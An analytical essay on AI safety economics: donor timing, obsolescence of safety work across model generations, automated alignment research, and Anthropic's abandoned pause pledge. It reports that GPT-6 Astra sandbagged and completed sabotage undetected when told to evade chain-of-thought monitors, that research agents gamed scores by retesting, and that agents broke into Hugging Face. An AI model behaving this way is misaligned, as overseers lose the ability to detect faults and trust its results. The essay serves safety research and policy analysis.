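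Actual spending doesn't seem to have caught up. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's largest donors, gave more than $600 million to all causes in fiscal 2025 and had about $21 billion left. That is roughly 3% of their fortune in a year, the same as the upper estimate for AI safety donors in 2022. They want to give faster, but their fortune keeps growing.

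The main changes since 2022 strengthen the case for spending faster, especially for donors who already have cash. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Once they can, they may fund many of the projects that need money now, which would make a pound spent later less useful. If the new money makes an extra pound 20% less effective next year, a donor who waits needs a 25% return to break even, even if there is no chance that AI arrives first.

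A shortage of good projects may now be limiting spending. Leicht warns in *The Flood* that only a handful of AI policy groups in Washington can absorb large donations, so new donors may either overload them and provoke a political backlash or hold back. He wants donors to build a wider field first. In technical research, Coefficient Giving is looking for founders of ambitious new safety projects through *Project Tailwind*, which according to *Open Thread 451* offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Shapira (2026) reports in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by the early Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, planned to give away $20–40 million in its 2026 round.

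Founding new organisations follows Ord's advice to build capacity first, but he gave it when the danger seemed decades away. An organisation that takes two years to hire its staff will be little help if the critical moment comes in 2027. Donors who take that possibility seriously should also give more to teams that already exist. Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, was ready when OpenAI needed outsiders to investigate how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

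Much of the money for AI safety now also depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely these companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude and thought the true figure might be higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

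Systematic risk can favour keeping shares rather than selling them to fund safety work now. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or to stall. If it advances quickly, a donor's shares double and each pound spent on safety work does three units of good. If it stalls, the shares lose 80% and each pound does one unit. A pound spent today does two units of good on average. A pound left in shares does ½ × 2 × 3 + ½ × 0.2 × 1 = 3.1 units on average, although the shares earn only 10% on average, because they are worth most when safety work does the most good.

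But fast progress also leaves less time to use the money. If she has only a one-in-three chance of selling the shares and funding useful work before the critical moment, a pound left in them achieves 1.1 units, and she should spend it today.

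## Safety work on successive generations of AI models

Anyone who pays for AI safety work also has to consider how long it will stay useful. A test written for one AI model may reveal little about the model that replaces it six months later, whereas a flood wall built in 2026 will hold back the same river in 2056. This loss of usefulness is unrelated to impatience or growing wealth, and it can reduce the present value of the work far more than either.

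### A simple model of obsolescence

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. Suppose developers replace their models every T years, and a fraction τ of the value of existing safety work carries over each time. The obsolescence rate is then:

λ = −ln τ / T

If a generation lasts half a year and 70% of the value of safety work carries over to the next, λ is −ln(0.7) / 0.5, or about 71% a year. Because λ is a continuously compounded rate, the work keeps 49% of its value after a year (0.7 × 0.7). If 95% carries over, λ is about 10% a year, and the work keeps about 90% of its value after a year.

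To value the work over time, the analyst adds the ordinary discount rate r and subtracts γ, the yearly growth of what is at stake:

net rate = r + λ − γ

The table leaves out growth in the stakes. Its last two columns give a safeguard's total future benefit in years of its present benefit.

| Carried over per generation | Value left after 5 years, r = 1% | Value left after 5 years, r = 3% | Total benefit, r = 1% | Total benefit, r = 3% |
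|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 95% | 57% | 52% | 8.9 years | 7.5 years |
| 100% | 95% | 86% | 100 years | 33 years |

Raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% lowers the value of safety work after five years by about a tenth. Lowering the share of the work that carries over to each new model generation from 95% to 70% divides that value by 21. The two-point increase in the discount rate lowers the value as much as losing one more percent of the work with each generation. The choice between 1% and 3% matters a great deal for a safeguard that lasts forever, but hardly at all for one that expires within a few model releases.

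The stakes grow if people rely on AI more heavily or if models become capable of more harm. Suppose they grow by 20% a year and r is 3%. Work that keeps 95% of its value per generation has a net rate of about −7%, so it becomes more valuable every year. Work that keeps 70% still has a net rate of 54%. Stakes can't grow by 20% a year forever, so an analyst should forecast them for a limited number of years.

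### Rate or benefit estimate?

Freeman and Groom would include λ in the estimate of benefits, not in the discount rate. The case for this is especially strong here because λ is so large. Discounting a whole programme at 74% shrinks its costs as well as its benefits. A £1 million wage bill due next year would count as £476,000, even though wages don't become obsolete.

A single obsolescence rate also misrepresents a programme whose parts become obsolete at different speeds. Suppose half of a programme's value carries over at 70% per generation and the other half at 95%. The equivalent annual obsolescence rate is 36% over one year, 23% over five and 17% over ten, because the longer-lasting half makes up a growing share of the value that remains. An analyst who uses the average of the two halves' annual rates, 41%, values the programme's benefits in year ten at less than a tenth of their true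 worth.

Obsolescence, like the risk of extinction, depends on decisions. Suppose a developer can switch to a new design that is cheaper to train but makes a £50 million monitoring system useless. The £50 million is a cost of the switch, but an analyst who treats λ as a fixed feature of the world will leave it out.

A better approach is to list each piece of safety work and forecast how much of it will still be useful for the next few models. Developers could check these forecasts by running old tools on new models. If a monitor catches 80% of planted sabotage attempts by one model and 56% by its successor, τ is 56/80, or 0.7.

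These forecasts should include the chance that a new model design suddenly eliminates most of the value of earlier safety work. If nine generations in ten preserve 95% of that value and one in ten preserves only 20%, the average preserved per generation is 87.5%. The expected value remaining after five years is then about 26%, compared with the 60% that someone would predict from a typical generation.

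### How long a generation lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what language models can do, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, no later model has led for a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

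Seven weeks is too short for T in most cases, because a rival's release doesn't make a company's work on its own model obsolete. The pace of releases within one company is a better guide. According to Epoch AI's list of releases, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and five successors over the following year, about one every two and a half months. Many of these were modest upgrades, so most safety work probably still applied after each one.

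T and τ must therefore describe the same interval. Losing 30% of the work every half-year is the same as losing about 9% every seven weeks. An analyst who combined the 30% loss with the seven-week interval would get a λ of 265% and conclude that 93% of the work would be lost within a year.

Old models can also stay in use after new ones are released. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it for years, so work on its faults keeps some value after researchers have moved on to newer models.

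### What carries over

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 provides evidence of both kinds. One way to supervise a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In mid-2025, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this method valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra confirms that the method works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

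Other work kept its value, such as OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) from earlier testing periods, which it reused to test Astra. Astra resisted jailbreaks better than Sol. It also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags depend partly on reading the chain of thought, though, some of the drop may reflect weaker monitoring.

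Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable. Such a standard would let companies choose a lower λ by giving up some designs to keep a tool that works on all their models.

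Training methods may last longer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways to reduce ten common faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. A leading method for each fault still worked when the researchers applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size.

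The recipe carried over, but developers would still have to retrain each new model with it. Its success on a larger model may not extend to a new generation with a different design. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is now a large part of how developers train their models. Their results do suggest that tuning a method to several different tests helps it last. Methods that the agents tuned this way also worked on unseen tests, while methods tuned to a single test did not.

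Tests and thresholds seem to go out of date fastest. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, originally tied safeguards to levels of capability that its models might reach. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. These tests can therefore no longer show that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't show that it is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available before such studies finish. With half-year generations and a τ of 0.7, a study that takes a year has lost about half its value by the time it is done.

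According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced some detailed testing rules with general ones in 2024, partly because new research can make specific methods outdated. In 2026, it revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May.

The policy's procedures have lasted longer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version, from September 2023, required the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Eight revisions later the post still exists, and staff can report breaches through several channels. Its survival doesn't prove that it works, but an officer who can order new tests remains useful after the old ones are out of date.

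Most safety work contains both perishable and durable parts.

| Type of work | Perishable part | Durable part |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Questions and pass marks | Skilled testers and records of past results |
| Jailbreak testing | Attacks that new models resist | Systems that generate new attacks |
| Training against a fault | The retrained model | The recipe, if researchers tested it broadly |
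| Reading the chain of thought | A monitor tuned to one model | Logs, reviewers and rules on readable designs |
| Incident reporting | Advice about one model | Reporting channels and legal powers |

Anthropic's testing of its safeguards against jailbreaks shows how a company can move from short-lived findings to a reusable method. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October with an automated system, ahead of its January 2027 target. Once developers have fixed the jailbreaks the system finds, they can run it again on the next set of safeguards.

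Developers also carry over evidence about safety from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that current ones have no severe hidden faults. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models deserves some weight, but less after a design change than after a routine upgrade.

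### If the same work will be cheaper later

Obsolescence makes early work less valuable, and falling costs give developers another reason to wait. Chen and colleagues estimated that an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. They gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose methods. The automated researchers beat the best human proposal for all seven faults that people worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running five of them for that long cost about $130, not counting the computers that train the models.

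The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, the cost difference is large enough to affect decisions about timing. Suppose a model due in two years, four generations from now, will need a safeguard that costs 100 to develop today and will cost 10 by then. At a τ of 0.7, 24% of today's work will still be useful when that model arrives, so the equivalent of one complete safeguard costs 417 if developed now. At a τ of 0.95 it costs 123, which is still far more than the 10 it would cost to wait.

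This applies only if nobody needs the safeguard before then and the later work can be finished in time. Faults in models already in use need attention now. Chen and colleagues also warn that some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow however little the researcher costs. Safety research could then fall behind the development of new capabilities, where feedback comes more quickly.

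Automated researchers also depend on tests. They did well on faults that already had good tests, but they have nothing to improve against when a fault is new or too rare to have one. Money spent now on measuring such faults could therefore make later automated work more productive, even though the first versions of the tests will become outdated.

For later work to be cheap, people must also be able to trust the AI agents doing the research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that tested the same model repeatedly in the hope of a lucky score. None of it affected the methods reported in the study. Anthropic's summary of the study is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. But the Astra results suggest that later models may reveal less. The saving from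 waiting therefore depends partly on a monitoring method that may not work on later models.

The researchers also tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that raised the safety score of an early version of Opus 4.8 to 65%, close to the 72% that the released model scored after Anthropic's full training. If this keeps working, each generation of models could do much of the routine safety work on the next. Developers would then have less reason to stockpile technical fixes now and more reason to keep models readable and check their results.

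The cost of building institutions is unlikely to fall in the same way. Lower research costs don't make a legislature pass laws 37 times faster, and Anthropic describes its effort to get governments involved as a long-term project. If a regulator will be needed in 2029, legislators may have to start work on it now.

### When a future cost becomes a present one

A developer that plans to do safety work later may not do it when the time comes. People often give much more weight to the present than to any later date, a tendency economists call present bias. A simple model of this bias counts everything in the present in full and multiplies everything later by a fixed factor, here 0.6, with no other discounting.

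Suppose a company can bear a safety cost of 10 in year 3 to gain a benefit of 14 in year 4. Today both are in the future, so both shrink:

0.6 × (−10) + 0.6 × 14 = −6 + 8.4 = +2.4

The company promises to do it. When year 3 arrives, the cost counts in full and only the benefit shrinks:

−10 + 0.6 × 14 = −10 + 8.4 = −1.6

The company breaks its promise, even though neither the cost nor the benefit has changed. Economists call this time inconsistency, and a constant discount rate can't cause it. At 3% a year, the plan is worth 3.3 today and 3.6 in year 3, and it stays worthwhile at any rate below 40%. The falling rates that governments use for the distant future can cause similar reversals, but usually over decades.

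Present bias in a company can come from incentives as well as individual psychology. Managers who are judged on this year's sales may give little weight to a disaster that would happen under their successors.

But a broken promise doesn't prove present bias. Suppose the company learns in year 2 that the safeguard won't work well on new models, so the benefit is only 9. A company with no bias would then cancel it, because it costs 10. An unbiased company might also abandon a pause in development if rivals don't join it, because the pause might be worth 14 if every company pauses and only 6 if the others carry on.

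### Anthropic's pause pledge

Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026, 29 months later.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed one. This made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Politicians had shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

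Anthropic's main argument concerns competition. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one company pauses while less careful ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field advances. The company that pauses also loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

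Ambiguous tests are a good reason to replace the tests but a weak reason to drop a pause, since a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has more reason for caution. Anthropic applied extra safeguards in such cases. The competition argument is stronger, but it wasn't new. Anthropic says it knew from the start that it probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. By 2026, it had learned that they weren't helping.

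The new policy fits the competition argument fairly well. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained that risk, it promises to match their protection and to delay if necessary. A company that only wanted to avoid the cost of pausing would have little reason to keep these promises in its policy. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a lead and whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, so the promises may never take effect.

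The timing is ambiguous too. A company that responds to new information should change its plan when it learns something, while a company with present bias changes it when its obligations come due. Anthropic said it was acting before its models reached the higher levels. But two weeks earlier, according to its log of policy updates, it had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the next threshold for automated AI research, so new obligations may have been close.

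Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many informed outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. The latter view goes too far, because AI companies have since made real sacrifices. In August 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of projects paused until they met stricter security requirements. In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

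A simple account of present bias doesn't predict a voluntary delay like that. But the delay was much smaller than the open-ended pause Anthropic had once promised, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required it to stop for a year.

### Making promises last

In the example with a factor of 0.6, the company gains 1.6 by breaking its promise in year 3. An immediate penalty of more than 1.6 would make it keep its promise. If the penalty arrives a year later, the company counts only 60% of it, so the penalty has to be more than 2.7 to have the same effect. A penalty that follows a long court case is therefore a weak deterrent for a company that cares mostly about the present.

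But a penalty also punishes a company that weakens its promise because it has learned something new. A notice period removes the effect of present bias and still lets the company respond to evidence. Suppose the company has to announce any weakening of its promise a year before the change takes effect. In year 2, the cost and the benefit are both still in the future, so the company values the plan at +2.4 and keeps it. If it has learned that the benefit is only 9, it values the plan at 0.6 × (9 − 10), or −0.6, and cancels it.

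Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish changes on or before the day they take effect, so it has no minimum notice period. A one-year period may be too long when models change every few months, because an outdated rule could stay in force for several generations. Six months would be a reasonable compromise if companies could strengthen their promises immediately.

Solving the problem of competition requires rules that apply to every developer, and neither a penalty nor a notice period solves it. Amodei now wants laws that would require independent tests, outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and risk assessments before companies train new models. The laws would let regulators block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance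 of disaster, because the risk depends on how companies build it.

A new law can also weaken existing duties. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, objected that the bill would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Existing laws in California and New York mainly require companies to publish and maintain their own safety frameworks. Such laws do little to hold a company to a burdensome promise if it can rewrite its framework whenever it likes.

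Legislators can set a precise safety rule, such as a pass mark on a named test, or a general duty to make a strong argument for safety. A precise rule is easy to enforce but soon goes out of date. A general duty lasts longer, but the company can decide that its own argument is strong. Anthropic moved from precise rules towards a general duty and acknowledged that developers may disagree about what counts as good evidence. The best solution is probably to write the general duty into law and let an independent body choose the tests and update them for each generation of models.

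Audits help most when the auditor judges the substance. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether the company followed its procedures. Separate reviewers assess the reasoning in some of its risk reports and publish their disagreements. Publicity makes it more embarrassing to abandon a promise, but a company willing to accept the embarrassment can still do so.

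Earmarking money in advance can reduce what a company has to pay later. If it puts 2 of the 10 into a restricted fund, only 8 remains to be paid in year 3, and the plan is worth 0.4 instead of −1.6. A fund also suits work that quickly becomes outdated. Tests written in 2026 may be useless by 2029, but money set aside in 2026 can pay for tests of the 2029 models. It can't easily pay for a pause, though, because most of the cost is lost sales and a lost lead, and for a large developer those losses could exceed any safety fund.
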